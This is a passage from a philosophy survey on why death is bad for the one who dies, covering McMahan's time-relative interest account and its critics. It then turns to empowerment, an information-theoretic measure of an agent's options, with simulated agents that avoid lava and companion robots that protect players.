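McMahan returned to these problems in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Matthew Hanser reports in *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) that McMahan still described criteria for choosing the comparison but saw no way to justify calling them uniquely correct. Hanser objects with a case in which A kills B a few hours before some hit men would have done so. On McMahan's view, B loses only those hours, but if A had left B to the hit men, B would have lost many years. Hanser finds this unacceptable because B seems to suffer an equally serious harm either way.

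Under the 1988 rule, B loses decades if one gangster sent both A and the hit men, because removing the chain of causes behind A's shot also removes the hit men. If two gangsters hired them separately, B loses only hours. It is hard to see why B's loss should depend on who did the hiring.

McMahan argues in defence that if we imagine away the hit men, we must also imagine away whatever would have killed B next, such as a bus the following week, and there is no good place to stop. Stopping at a normal lifespan seems to imply that death can't be bad for anyone who has already lived longer. Stopping at the longest possible lifespan gives unacceptable results in other cases. He also thinks that killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect them, so A's act can be a grave wrong even if B lost very little. This answers the suspicion that the account lets A off lightly, but it does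 little to answer someone who simply pities B.

Hanser would give up the comparison altogether. Losing your sight is a harm, he suggests, because sight is an important human good, even if blindness happens to make your life go better. Death would be a harm for the same reason, since it takes away the basic powers of a living being, and those powers are just as valuable when someone has been hired to kill you. His account avoids the problem of second causes, but it implies that almost everyone suffers about the same harm in dying, whether they had ten years left or twenty. Hanser accepts this and says that we should still rescue the person with twenty years left, because they would receive the greater benefit. But to know how great the benefit is, we need to know when each person would otherwise have died, so we still have to ask what would have happened.

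### Recent defences of the account

In *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, McClure derives the harm thesis from the principle that a future is bad for you at a given moment if another future open to you then would contain more welfare. McClure treats dying as an empty future with a welfare of 0, so dying is bad for you if any future open to you has a welfare above 0. McClure also proposes a stronger version, on which a future is bad for you only if a better one is open. This version implies that death is not always bad.

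One objection is that, if you could have a future worth 100 or one worth 99, the principle makes the second bad. McClure accepts this because badness comes in degrees, and the future worth 99 is only slightly bad. He borrows an example in which a senior academic stops a brilliant junior colleague from taking up a fellowship so that she can teach a course for him. This harms her, but she still has a good career, and the harm is much smaller than if she had died in a bicycle accident on her way to work.

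It is harder to say which futures count as open. McClure says they need not be limited to those that the laws of nature allow. But then a patient in agony has a better future open to her, in which a miracle cures her, and the possibilities are again unlimited, as they were for Nagel. McClure agrees that several open futures would need some weighting but leaves aside how to weight them, which is the problem McMahan was trying to solve.

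McClure also considers letting "open" carry over, so that if one moment is open to you and a second is open from the first, the second is also open to you. Death would then be bad for anyone whose future contains any good stretch. In the reversed version of Hilda's case, her death would be bad for her because the last five years, at +4 each, are better than nothing, even though she would have to live through 25 terrible years to reach them. The principle supports the claim that death can be bad well, but it doesn't reliably measure how bad a death is.

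Mosakas uses the deprivation account to argue for life extension. Most people judge their lives worth living, so treatments that delay ageing would be good for most of us if the extra years were healthy. People whose bodies did not age would still die of accidents and diseases, so Mosakas is not arguing for immortality.

This argument has to compare a life with the treatment to a life without it. It can't rely on how bad death in old age is now, because on McMahan's account Gerry's heart attack deprived him of very little. In McMahan's example, Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an eighteen-year-old, while his equally old friend Fred gets none. On the first day of Faust's new life, a bus kills them both. Faust's death is much worse than Fred's because it deprives him of a second youth, but Faust is no more unfortunate than Fred overall. Life extension would make accidental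 deaths worse in the same way, and it could still be good for the people who had it.

Mosakas's main opponent is Leon Kass, who thinks it wiser to accept our mortality. Kass doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis. Mosakas answers that the extra years only have to contain more good than bad, even if they are worse than the earlier ones. If thirty extra years are worth 5 each to someone whose years used to be worth 8, they still add 150 to the total value of their life.

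Kass also claims that we take life seriously only because our time is short. This is a greater threat to the argument, because it concerns every year of the longer life. Eighty years worth 8 each come to 640, whereas 110 years worth 5.5 each come to only 605. So if expecting a longer life made every year sufficiently worse, the shorter life would be better on the life comparative account too. Mosakas replies that projects such as raising a family give our lives meaning, and that having more time wouldn't weaken them. He adds that people with longer lives would know that they could still die, and that believers who expect an eternal afterlife are still capable of deep love. His reply seems more plausible than Kass's prediction, but nobody has yet lived such a life. Mosakas also allows that unfair access, population pressure or the risks of the treatments could outweigh the benefit to those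 who live longer.

Shelly Kagan raises a more basic worry about very short lives. Dying at fifty is worse for someone than dying at ninety, dying at ten is worse still, and so on down to a life of one second. Yet if the person never exists, nobody is worse off, and Kagan finds this sudden change hard to believe. Mosakas replies that being deprived of something means having a worse life than you would otherwise have had, which requires two possible lives of the same person. Someone who dies after one second could have lived longer, but if nobody ever exists, there are no such lives to compare.

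This explains the sudden change, but not why we should accept that someone who dies after one second loses more than anyone else. Mosakas himself doubts that a human being so young can lose anything, because it has no psychological life yet. The life comparative formula can't reflect that doubt, because it counts a lost year the same however weak the psychological ties between the one who dies and the person who would have lived it.

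## The time-relative interest account

McMahan's time-relative interest account adds psychological ties to the calculation of how bad a death is. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan derives his discount for weak ties from a more general view about how much reason we have to care about our own futures. His argument for that view begins with a puzzle about survival.

### Identity and what matters in survival

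A smoker who quits for fear of getting cancer in thirty years has a concern for their own future that differs in kind from their concern for a friend's. Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what makes this concern rational, although the natural explanation is that the smoker is the person who would have the cancer.

Parfit's argument uses a thought experiment about identical triplets. One, the patient, has a dying body and a healthy brain. The other two have healthy bodies but have lost their upper brains. A surgeon divides the patient's upper brain and puts one half into each brother's body. People can survive the loss of half the upper brain, so if only one half had survived the operation, the patient would have woken up in that brother's body. When both halves survive, there are two people. The patient can't be both, because they are different from each other, and nothing makes him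 one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the patient no longer exists.

Yet the operation is nowhere near as bad for the patient as an ordinary death. Two people wake up with his memories, character and plans, and beforehand he has the same sort of reason to care about what happens to them as he would have to care about his own future. So the ties that normally come with identity must be what makes this concern rational. This also affects ordinary lives, because identity is all or nothing, while the ties come in degrees. If the ties are what matter, you have less reason to care about the parts of your future to which your ties are weak, whereas identity would give you equal reason to care about every part.

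McMahan differs from Parfit in two ways. Parfit thought psychological ties could hold between you and a perfect replica made at the moment your body was destroyed. McMahan thinks only the same working brain can carry them, so he would have no self-interested reason to look forward to his replica's future. He also thinks a minimal tie remains as long as the brain can support consciousness. If someone were about to erase your whole psychology while you stayed awake, and then torture your body, it would still seem rational for you to dread the torture.

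McKerlie (2005), in *The Ethics of Killing*, a review of McMahan's book of that name, raises a problem for McMahan that Parfit avoids. For Parfit, personal identity consists in psychological ties, so it makes sense for our concern to weaken as they do. For McMahan, you remain the same person as long as enough of your brain stays capable of consciousness, even if you lose all your memories, so it is unclear why psychological ties should matter so much to your own good. *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* raises a similar objection and proposes that, more fundamentally, death harms us by ending the body's life processes, such as breathing and circulation.

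### The cure that erases memory and character

McMahan answers this question with an example, which Dossena (2024) quotes in full in *O dano da morte*, a Portuguese paper on objections to the account. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years, without pain or disability. A treatment reliably cures it but also wipes out all your memories and radically changes your character. Other people who took it have nearly always had long, happy lives, with values quite unlike their old ones. With the treatment, you could expect about sixty more years, and those years alone would be better than your whole life would be if you refused.

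McMahan thinks most of us would at least doubt that taking the treatment is wise, and many would be deeply opposed to it. If identity were what mattered, refusing would clearly be foolish, because on McMahan's own theory you would survive the treatment and have far more good life.

I would be surprised if everyone agreed.

The example is also distracting because it makes you think of the parents and friends you would no longer recognise, and sorrow for them is not concern for yourself. The torture case seems to conflict with it too. If bare consciousness is enough to make you dread pain, it is odd that it does so little to make sixty happy years worth having. McMahan accepts both judgments, saying that bare consciousness supports much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits, and especially about events in the distant future.

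### The formula

On McMahan's view, the strength of your interest in a future good depends on how great the good is and on how strong the ties are between you now and you when you would enjoy it. As Dossena reports, McMahan multiplies the two, giving the ties a value between 0 and 1. The loss in dying is the sum of these products:

*Loss = the sum, over all the future times the person would have lived, of (the good at that time × the strength of the ties between the person at death and the person at that time)*

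Bad things count as negative goods. Honma (本間, 2025), in *なぜ胎児の死は悪くないのか*, a Japanese paper on why the death of a fetus is not bad, gives an example. Someone dies who would have had 100 units of welfare one year later and another 100 a year after that. The psychological ties between the person at death and at those two later times would have been 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5 = 130, while on the life comparative account it is 200. The two accounts would agree if the ties were 1 throughout, so they differ most where the ties are weak, as with fetuses, infants, people with advanced dementia and animals.

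In the cure example, at 8 units a year, the formula gives five years with full ties a value of 40 and sixty years a value of 480 before any discount. Refusing the treatment is better only if your ties to your later self are below 40 ÷ 480, or about 0.08. At 0.25, the treatment would be worth 120, three times as much as refusing. Anyone who refuses for self-interested reasons must therefore think that losing memory and character destroys nearly all of what matters.

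Several things determine how strong the ties are. The most familiar is psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. At seventy you may remember nothing of being ten, but you remember being forty, and at forty you remembered being ten. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, quotes McMahan's fuller measure, psychological unity. It depends on how much of a person's mental life lasts through the period, how rich that mental life is, and how far earlier and later mental states refer to each other, as a plan refers to the act that later carries it out. Richness matters because a simple creature with a few unchanging dispositions would keep nearly all of its mental life, but there would be very little of it.

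This description gives no rule for calculating a number, and the decimals in the literature are illustrations. The account is better at ranking deaths where the psychological ties differ greatly than at measuring any one loss.

### Why an infant or fetus loses little

On the life comparative account, the worst time to die is just after you begin to exist. McMahan thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, some 22 to 28 weeks after conception. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, he doubts that dying at 28 weeks could be worse for a fetus than dying is for a teenager.

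A newborn is not aware of itself or its future, so it has no plans or wishes for later life. It will remember nothing of this time, and it has hardly any beliefs or character to carry forward. Its future is long, but its psychological ties to that future are close to zero, so the value of the future multiplied by the strength of the ties is small. McMahan says that the future the infant loses "might just as well have belonged to someone else". Suppose a newborn would have had eighty years at 8 units each, with ties of 0.05, and a twenty-year-old would have had sixty years at 8 units each, with ties averaging 0.7. The newborn loses 640 × 0.05 = 32 units and the twenty-year-old loses 480 × 0.7 = 336. On this view, a death immediately after someone begins to exist is hardly different from that individual never existing.

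McMahan concludes that abortion frustrates at most a weak interest of the fetus. Someone could reply that a fetus has a moral status that makes killing it wrong even though the killing barely harms it. McMahan challenges them to explain why adult mammals, whose minds are more developed, lack the same status.

He also appeals to how people react to miscarriage. He estimates that two of every three human embryos die before birth. If those deaths were as bad for the victims as the deaths of children, anyone who believes that we begin at conception should regard them as a continuing catastrophe, yet societies spend little on preventing them. Millum adds that the United States had 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008 and 2,471,984 other deaths, but research on preventing miscarriage received only a small part of the national child health institute's budget of roughly $1.3 billion. This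 evidence is suggestive, but people may also neglect miscarriages because they happen early and out of sight, or because they seem impossible to prevent.

Some philosophers reach similar conclusions without McMahan's view of psychological ties. Peter Singer holds that killing a person is normally worse than killing another being because it thwarts many preferences about the future. Joel Feinberg gives special importance to aims such as raising a family or writing a book. Infants have neither such preferences nor such aims, so someone who would take the cure could still think that infants lose less than adults by dying.

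A comatose infant is a harder case for McMahan. Julian Kanu thinks that death would seriously harm such an infant. McMahan's account does not explain this, and Kanu proposes a "biological account of death" that does. *Against the biological account of death* (2026) replies that McMahan's account fits other judgments that Kanu's cannot, and that we have reason to distrust our reaction to the comatose infant.

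### Bradley's defence of the life comparative account

Ben Bradley thinks death is typically worse the earlier it comes. In *The Worst Time to Die* (2008), he argues that views on which it is worst to die in early adulthood face fatal objections. Among other things, he criticizes McMahan's remark that, if identity were what mattered, it would be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds of beginning to exist.

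Bradley replies that preventing a great harm is not always important. Suppose a doctor cures your fatal disease, and you live ten more years before something else kills you and deprives you of another ten. You can't complain that the doctor deprived you of the second ten, because you would not have had them without the cure either. Similarly, preventing a fetus from existing would spare it a great loss without giving it any of the life it would have lost.

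Millum agrees with Bradley about this, and notes that McMahan recognises the point later in his book. But McMahan's argument doesn't depend on the remark. We could look for ways to save the fetuses that now miscarry, which would give them the life they would otherwise lose. If the life comparative account is correct, we have powerful reasons to look for them, but hardly anyone thinks we have such reasons.

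Bradley answers instead that the fetus suffers a great harm, but that this harm matters less morally because the fetus has a lower moral status. Millum objects that we usually judge how important it is to prevent a harm by first asking how bad it is for the victim. People who are untroubled by early miscarriage do not seem to think that an immense harm has befallen someone unimportant. McKerlie takes the appeal to status more seriously, and reactions to miscarriage are poor evidence against it, since both explanations predict them. The case of the cure is better evidence, because the twenty-year-old has full moral status with or without the treatment. If the sixty years still seem to matter less to that person, status can't be the reason.

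Bradley has since offered a view for those who can't accept that a fetus loses so much. He multiplies the life comparative loss by the highest degree to which the victim has so far been a subject of welfare, meaning a being capable of whatever welfare consists in, such as pleasure. An embryo has a degree of 0, so it loses nothing. Honma objects that Bradley gives no reason why having a capacity to a low degree should shrink the loss, whereas McMahan's discount follows from an argument about what we have reason to care about. Bradley admits he has no convincing explanation. His view also gives full weight to the sixty years after the cure, so people who would refuse the treatment have a reason to prefer McMahan's.

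### Broome's cases and the problem of changing interests

John Broome argues that the account gives incoherent advice. Suppose a doctor has two patients, a newborn and a 20-year-old, and each has a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless she treats it now. She can treat only one, and whichever she treats will live to 80. The 20-year-old has much stronger psychological ties to the future, so the account seems to favour treating the 20-year-old. But in thirty years, the former newborn will stand to lose fifty years of life and the other patient only thirty, and the doctor will wish she had treated the newborn instead.

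Millum replies that Broome misreads McMahan, and that the ties that matter are those at the time of the death, not at the time of the decision. The doctor should therefore treat the newborn and will have no reason to regret it. McMahan reports that he and Broome agreed in 2013 that Broome's objection rested on a misinterpretation.

Broome's later objections are harder to dismiss. He imagines a woman who, at 95, would remember much of her life at 30 but little of her life at 90. At 90 she needs a painful treatment to survive for five more years. The treatment would be in her interest relative to herself at 30 but not at 90, so at 30 she would have reason to stop herself from refusing it later. McMahan answers that the case is impossible, because any memory of being 30 that she has at 95 must also be in her brain at 90. He accepts, though, that interests at different times can conflict, and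 that it can be rational to frustrate a later interest. Parfit's example is a young Russian socialist who signs away the estates he will inherit, in a form he can't revoke alone, because he fears losing his ideals. Many readers think this is rational, which suggests that such conflicts are a fact about people rather than a flaw in McMahan's theory.

Broome also argues that the account ranks lives in a circle. Suppose a life has welfare of 1, −1 and 4 in three successive periods, written (1, −1, 4). Its total is 4, so it is better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than a life that ends after the first period, (1). But if the person's psychological ties at the end of the first period are 1 to the second period and 0.2 to the third, the future in (1, −1, 4) is then worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. Dying at that point, which gives the life (1), therefore seems better than living on. McMahan replies that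 this last comparison is about what the person has an interest in at that moment, while the other two are about how good whole lives are, so they don't contradict each other.

The reply removes the contradiction but limits the account to measuring how much people at a given moment have reason to care about what they would lose. The account can't determine which life is better. McMahan therefore prefers to call a fetus's death a lesser misfortune rather than a less bad event.

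Tim Campbell found a circle that this reply doesn't remove. Alex and Ben are newborns, and there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies as a newborn | Dies at 80 |
| Y | Dies at 30 | Dies at 80 |
| Z | Dies at 70 | Dies as a newborn |

Y is better than X, because Alex gains thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Z is better than Y if saving a young adult matters more than saving a newborn. X is better than Z, because when we can save only one of two newborns, we should save the one who would live longer. So whichever outcome we choose, another is better.

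McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, accepts the circle. If Alex reaches 30, he will have a strong interest in the next forty years, but if he dies at birth, he will never have had one. The same years therefore matter more in some comparisons than in others. With all three outcomes available, McMahan sees a strong case for Y, which contains the most life, 110 years against 80 in X and 70 in Z. If X became unavailable, he would choose Z over Y. It is strange that losing X, which nobody was going to choose, should change which of the other two you ought to choose. McMahan explains why this happens, but his explanation doesn't make it seem less strange, and the objection is still a serious problem for his view.

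If interests at many times can matter, we also need a way to combine them. Suppose one person dies at 20 and another at 40, and each would have had twenty more equally good years. If we added up every interest each person ever had in avoiding their death, one for each day of their life, the older person's death would be about twice as bad because that person had lived longer. A more plausible rule counts only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event. That will usually be the interest at the time of the event, so these two deaths come out about equally bad. The rule works less well when a person's interests conflict, as the socialist's do, because we then have to weigh the interest in favour against the interest opposed.

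### Injuries before birth

McMahan needs to count later interests because of cases like this one. A fetus will have episodes of severe pain in middle age unless a doctor treats it in the womb. Its present interest in the treatment is faint, because it has almost no psychological ties to its middle-aged self, but the doctor plainly should treat it. McMahan answers that we must consider every interest our actions affect, including those that don't exist yet, and the middle-aged person will have a strong interest in avoiding the pain. Abortion is different because it leaves no later person with interests to frustrate.

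McKerlie thinks this reply makes the account less distinctive. It was distinctive because it gave the fetus little stake in the good and bad things in its later life. If later interests count as well, the account will usually agree with the ordinary view, on which all of a person's future matters equally, and will differ only when a choice decides whether there will be a later person at all.

The difference between death and injury produces an apparent paradox, which Millum raises and tries to solve. Suppose a newborn will die unless doctors give it a treatment that leaves it with a permanent disability. Suppose also that a full life is eighty healthy years, that a year with the disability is worth half a healthy one, and that we count only a quarter of what a newborn loses by dying. Death then counts as a loss of 80 × 0.25 = 20 healthy years and the disability as a loss of 80 × 0.5 = 40,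 so it looks better to let the child die, even though life with the disability is worth living. Millum replies that when a choice decides whether someone will go on living, we should judge both outcomes by that person's interests at the time. The disability then counts as a loss of 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10 healthy years, which is less than 20, so the doctors should save the child.

McMahan has come to doubt his own explanation of why prenatal injury is wrong. He imagines a pregnant woman who refuses folic acid supplements and takes daily saunas, knowing that both choices raise the risk of spina bifida. Her daughter is born with a serious case. Because of the condition, the daughter grows up to have a different career, partner and children from those she would otherwise have had, and these are the things she cares about. She may never have reason to regret the injury, so it is hard to say that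 it frustrated her later interests. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem.

McMahan now thinks that injuring a fetus that will go on to live is much like bringing a less well-off person into existence instead of a better-off one. One woman injures her fetus, so that her child has a lifetime welfare of 1,000 instead of 1,300. Another chooses to implant an embryo that will have a life worth 1,000 instead of a different embryo whose life would have been worth 1,300. On McMahan's account, there is no significant moral difference between these acts. He concedes that most people think the injury is worse, because it makes someone's life worse than it would have been.

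McKerlie suggests that if a person's overall interests can favour the life without the injury, whatever she prefers, her time-relative interests may be objective in the same way. That would restore the explanation McMahan gave up, but it would also imply that her interests at forty favour a life without the partner and children she loves. This is difficult to believe if those interests are supposed to reflect what she has reason to care about at the time.

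### Interests that exist only if the person lives

In *Killing and the Time-relative Interest Account* (2011), Nils Holtug argues that the account depends on "actualism", the view that satisfying a future interest matters only if that interest will in fact exist. If a fetus dies, the interests it would have had as an adult will never exist, so on this view it does not matter that they would have been satisfied. Holtug finds this implausible.

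Actualism would be a poor basis for the account, and McMahan rejects it because it tends to justify whatever you choose. If you let the fetus live, its later interests will exist, and it will turn out to have been important to let it live. If you don't, those interests will never exist, and letting it live will turn out not to have mattered. McMahan instead distinguishes independent interests, which will exist whatever you choose, from dependent interests, which exist only if you make a certain choice. If you set a bomb that will injure a child in a hundred years, the child's interest in avoiding injury is independent of your act. The interests of the adult that a fetus would become depend on whether the fetus survives.

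McMahan can't say that dependent interests never count. Suppose doctors can save a fetus, but it will then have a few weeks of mild pleasure, some neutral years and months of intense suffering before it dies. He thinks they ought not to save it, although the interest in avoiding the suffering will exist only if they do. So he considers an asymmetry, on which the prospect of suffering gives us a reason to prevent a dependent interest from arising, but the prospect of benefits gives us no reason to bring one about. Many people similarly think it wrong to create a miserable child, but don't think anyone has to create a happy one.

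A related case is evidence against the asymmetry. Saving the fetus would cause it a few weeks of moderate suffering, followed by some neutral years and then many happy ones. McMahan suspects that most people would save it, and the distant happiness seems to be the reason. He therefore prefers a weaker version of the asymmetry, on which such benefits give us some reason to save the fetus, but less than if it already had a strong interest in them.

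The asymmetry might seem to imply that death is better for a fetus than even a very happy life. Suppose a fetus would have 200 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the strength of its psychological ties to that future is 0.05. If we discount the happiness to 10 and count the suffering in full, it seems better for the fetus to die. McMahan avoids this conclusion by holding that a benefit can make up for the suffering in a life even if it gives us no reason to bring about that life. This gives the right answer, but McKerlie, following doubts that McMahan himself raises, asks why benefits should be able to make up for suffering but not give us a reason to bring about a life.

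McKerlie's worry is the most serious one about McMahan's argument on abortion. If someone did explain the asymmetry, the explanation would presumably not rely on time-relative interests, and it might justify McMahan's conclusions without them. The worry is less serious for the formula as a measure of loss, because how much a fetus has at stake when it dies is a different question from what we ought to do about the life it might have had.

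### Pain after the ties have gone

Dossena defends the account against Broome's two-patient case and two other cases. One is Elizabeth Harman's case of Tommy, a horse with a serious disease. Without an operation, he will have five normal years and then several months of terrible suffering before he dies. With it, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then live well for fifteen years. Harman supposes that a horse has no psychological connections to itself five years later, so the account implies that Tommy has an interest in avoiding the two bad weeks but none in avoiding the terrible months, even though we should obviously operate.

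Dossena replies that Tommy will have a strong interest in avoiding the later suffering whether or not anyone operates, and that leaving him untreated would frustrate that interest. We therefore have to take it into account now, just as we do with the fetus that will have pain in middle age. Dossena adds that Tommy may also have a weak present interest, through overlapping chains of psychological links or the continued working of the same brain. This seems enough to explain why Tommy's owner should pay for the operation.

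Luciano Cunha's case is harder because it is about what a person has reason to choose for their own sake. A patient learns that Alzheimer's disease will destroy all their psychological connections to their present self within a year. They will also have a painful illness, and can choose to have it before the dementia or, in a much more severe form, afterwards. Suppose the early pain is 10 units with ties of strength 1, and the late pain is 40 units with ties of strength 0.1. On the time-relative account, each pain is multiplied by the strength of the ties, so the early pain matters more to the patient now, by 10 to 4. The patient should therefore choose the later pain, even though it is four times as bad. Cunha thinks this is plainly the wrong choice, and Dossena is inclined to agree.

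Dossena suggests that we have indirect self-interested reasons to protect interests we know we will have later, as long as some tie to our later self remains, and that these reasons weigh only a little less than direct ones. If these reasons give the late pain a weight of 0.8, it counts for 32, and the patient should choose the early pain.

But this solution threatens the argument for the discount. McMahan defended the discount by arguing that weak ties give us less reason to care about our later selves. If the patient has nearly full reason to care about pain after the dementia, weak ties barely reduce our concern for a later self who will exist anyway. They would make a large difference only when the choice decides whether there will be a later self, as it does with the cure and with death. Neither Parfit's triplets nor the torture case gives any reason to expect this difference. McMahan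 could keep the argument intact by insisting that the patient should choose the worse pain, but few people facing that choice would follow the advice.

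## Empowerment and the loss of all options

Both deprivation accounts need an estimate of how good a person's lost years would have been. An AI system that helps strangers rarely has one, so some researchers propose that it should protect how much a person can still bring about, which is easier to calculate. Their formulas don't measure how good a life is, but they still assign a score to death.

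### What empowerment measures

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the best-known of these measures, in a 2005 paper of the same name. Designers of artificial agents usually had to write a new objective for each task and adjust it by hand. Klyubin and his colleagues wanted a single objective that would suit any organism or robot.

*Empowerment*, the 2013 introduction to the subject, illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They can judge this without imagining all the ways their lives might go. A corkscrew leaves them better prepared, and so does being rich, healthy and free.

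To measure this, Klyubin and his colleagues turned to information theory. The entropy of something is how uncertain you are about it before you find out, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an even choice among sixteen things has 4 bits, and something certain has 0. For outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. The mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later senses is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces your uncertainty about what it will sense. Empowerment is the largest value this amount can take, over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions:

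*Empowerment = the maximum, over p(a), of [H(S) − H(S | A)]*

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses at the end of it, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. The horizon is the length of the sequence. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once you know A. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains that one part of such a difference rewards having a variety of reachable states, and the other rewards being sure which of them the agent will reach.

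The definition takes the maximum because the measure concerns what an agent could do. A woman who goes to work every weekday could stay at home, and her empowerment includes that option even if she never takes it.

Empowerment also depends on whether the agent can sense the result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as the options "available and visible to the organism". If you send a stranger an anonymous gift and hear no more about it, your power over what happens to the stranger adds nothing to your empowerment. This is something like Rosenbaum's experience requirement, except that it limits what counts as control rather than what counts as harm. Some versions avoid the limit by assuming that the agent can sense the whole world.

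### Three cases

Suppose you have sixteen possible actions, and each always leads to a different outcome. If you choose among them at random with equal probability, an observer has 4 bits of uncertainty about the outcome before learning your choice and none after, so your empowerment is 4 − 0 = 4 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that when each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions has 2 bits of empowerment. If it takes two steps, it has sixteen sequences of moves but only nine places to end up, because some sequences lead to the same place, such as left then right and up then down. Its empowerment is then log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

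Now suppose you have two buttons, one for each of two lamps, and each button lights the wrong lamp 10 per cent of the time. If you press each button half the time, the lamps are equally likely to come on, so H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows which button you pressed is still unsure which lamp will light. That uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so your empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The 10 per cent error rate removes nearly half your control. If you pressed the left button nine times in ten, the mutual information would be only 0.21 bits, but your empowerment would still be 0.53 bits, because you could press the buttons equally often.

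The third case is death. To apply the formula to a dead agent, we have to imagine that it still has a list of actions and that none of them makes any difference. Whatever the agent "does", there is one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Empowerment is still 0 if the world keeps changing. Suppose the dead agent could still sense the weather, which takes one of eight equally likely forms. H(S) is then 3 bits, but knowing the agent's actions would not reduce the uncertainty, so H(S | A) is also 3 bits and the difference is 0.

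Empowerment can't fall below zero, because on average, knowing what someone does can't make you less sure of the result. Death scores zero, so no life, however miserable, can score lower.

### What the score implies about death

These researchers propose a rule for designing agents, not a theory of why death is bad. The option-loss account is an inference from their formula that treats the score as a measure of how well off someone is. On this reading, death deprives you of whatever empowerment you would otherwise have had. You lose 4 bits at a time when you could have reached sixteen outcomes, and 5 bits at a time when you could have reached thirty-two. If an objective adds up scores over time, the loss recurs at every later step within its horizon. The loss doesn't depend on how much you would have enjoyed any of the outcomes.

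The 2013 introduction comes close to stating such a view when it says that, from the perspective of empowerment, "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". This is true in only one direction. Death removes all of a person's empowerment, but so would complete paralysis, and a completely paralysed person may still enjoy listening to music.

The introduction also gives an evolutionary reason for valuing options. An animal can't work out how everything it does will affect its chances of surviving and having offspring, so evolution has given it simpler guides, such as pain. A drive to keep its options open might be another. If so, options matter to an animal because they help it stay alive, whereas the option-loss account explains the value of staying alive by the options it preserves. Evidence that animals behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment would support the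 evolutionary claim but not the option-loss account.

### Avoiding lava without a penalty for dying

Salge and colleagues tested how an agent would behave if its only goal were to maximize its own empowerment. They built small block worlds inspired by the game Minecraft. On each turn, the agent could step in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of six sides, destroy a block it was carrying, or do nothing. For each of these twelve actions, the program worked out the situation that would result, tried 1,000 random sequences of fifteen further actions from there, and counted the different places where the agent ended up. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

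In one experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two. An agent next to lava died, after which its commands to move had no effect. The researchers set no penalty for dying and needed none, because all 1,000 of a dead agent's sequences of moves would end in the same place. In a typical run, the agent picked up a block of earth from one square away from the lava, put it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side without touching the lava. Nearly all the agents built a bridge immediately, although none had the goal of reaching the other side. Each step towards building the bridge, including picking up the block, gave the agent more places to go.

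In another experiment, lava spread from one corner every five turns. The agents mostly ignored it at first, because it cut off very few of the places they could reach. From about the tenth turn, the number of reachable places began to fall, and the agents started to react as the lava covered more ground. In one run the agent ended up on an island it had built in the lava, in another it ended up in tunnels underground, and in a third a dam and a trench stopped the lava.

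An agent can therefore avoid death without being told to. But these agents had a perfect model of their world, and a danger more than about fifteen steps away had no effect on them. The result also depends on the researchers' decision that a dead agent stays where it is and keeps receiving a score.

A sequence in which the agent walks up to the lava and dies still adds one to the count if no other sequence ends in the same place. So being able to die can raise an agent's score, although being dead gives it the lowest score possible. Salge and Polani (2017) describe a similar case in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, in which an agent might prefer a place from which it could jump off a cliff, but would not jump.

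### From the robot's options to a person's

Salge and Polani also propose that a robot maximize a person's empowerment. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's laws, which require robots to avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves. Robots would have trouble applying such laws, since even lawyers argue over what counts as harm, so Salge and Polani suggest quantities that a robot could calculate instead. They would replace the law against harm with human empowerment. The formula is the same as before, but it uses the person's actions and senses, and the robot chooses its own actions to maximize the result.

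In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them pass, so the robot prefers to stand there, but only when the person is close enough to benefit. A robot with the same objective might also stop a bullet, because the person's empowerment would fall to zero if the bullet killed them.

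Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied the idea to a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The companion acted on a combination of its own empowerment, the player's, and the influence its actions had on what the player sensed, which kept the two close together. In a scene that Salge and Polani reproduce, two enemies threaten both the companion and the player. The companion first gets out of danger, which it can do because the player has more health. It then kills the enemy that threatens the player, and finally the one that threatens itself. It looks only two steps ahead and has no rule about protecting the player.

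In another simulation, the player could shoot an arrow that would kill the companion. The companion's model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so the companion always avoided standing in the player's line of fire. The researchers reduced this avoidance by adding the assumption that the player would not kill the companion. They did not change the score for being dead, so how hard an agent works to avoid death depends on both how likely death is in its model and how its objective scores death.

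Salge and Polani do not claim to have a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots, and they name the horizon as a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon might save you from falling into a pit but would have no reason to discourage you from smoking. It might even object to a plaster cast, which restricts your movements for six weeks so that you can walk normally afterwards. The horizon could be longer, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with its length.

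### Power as the chance of attaining goals

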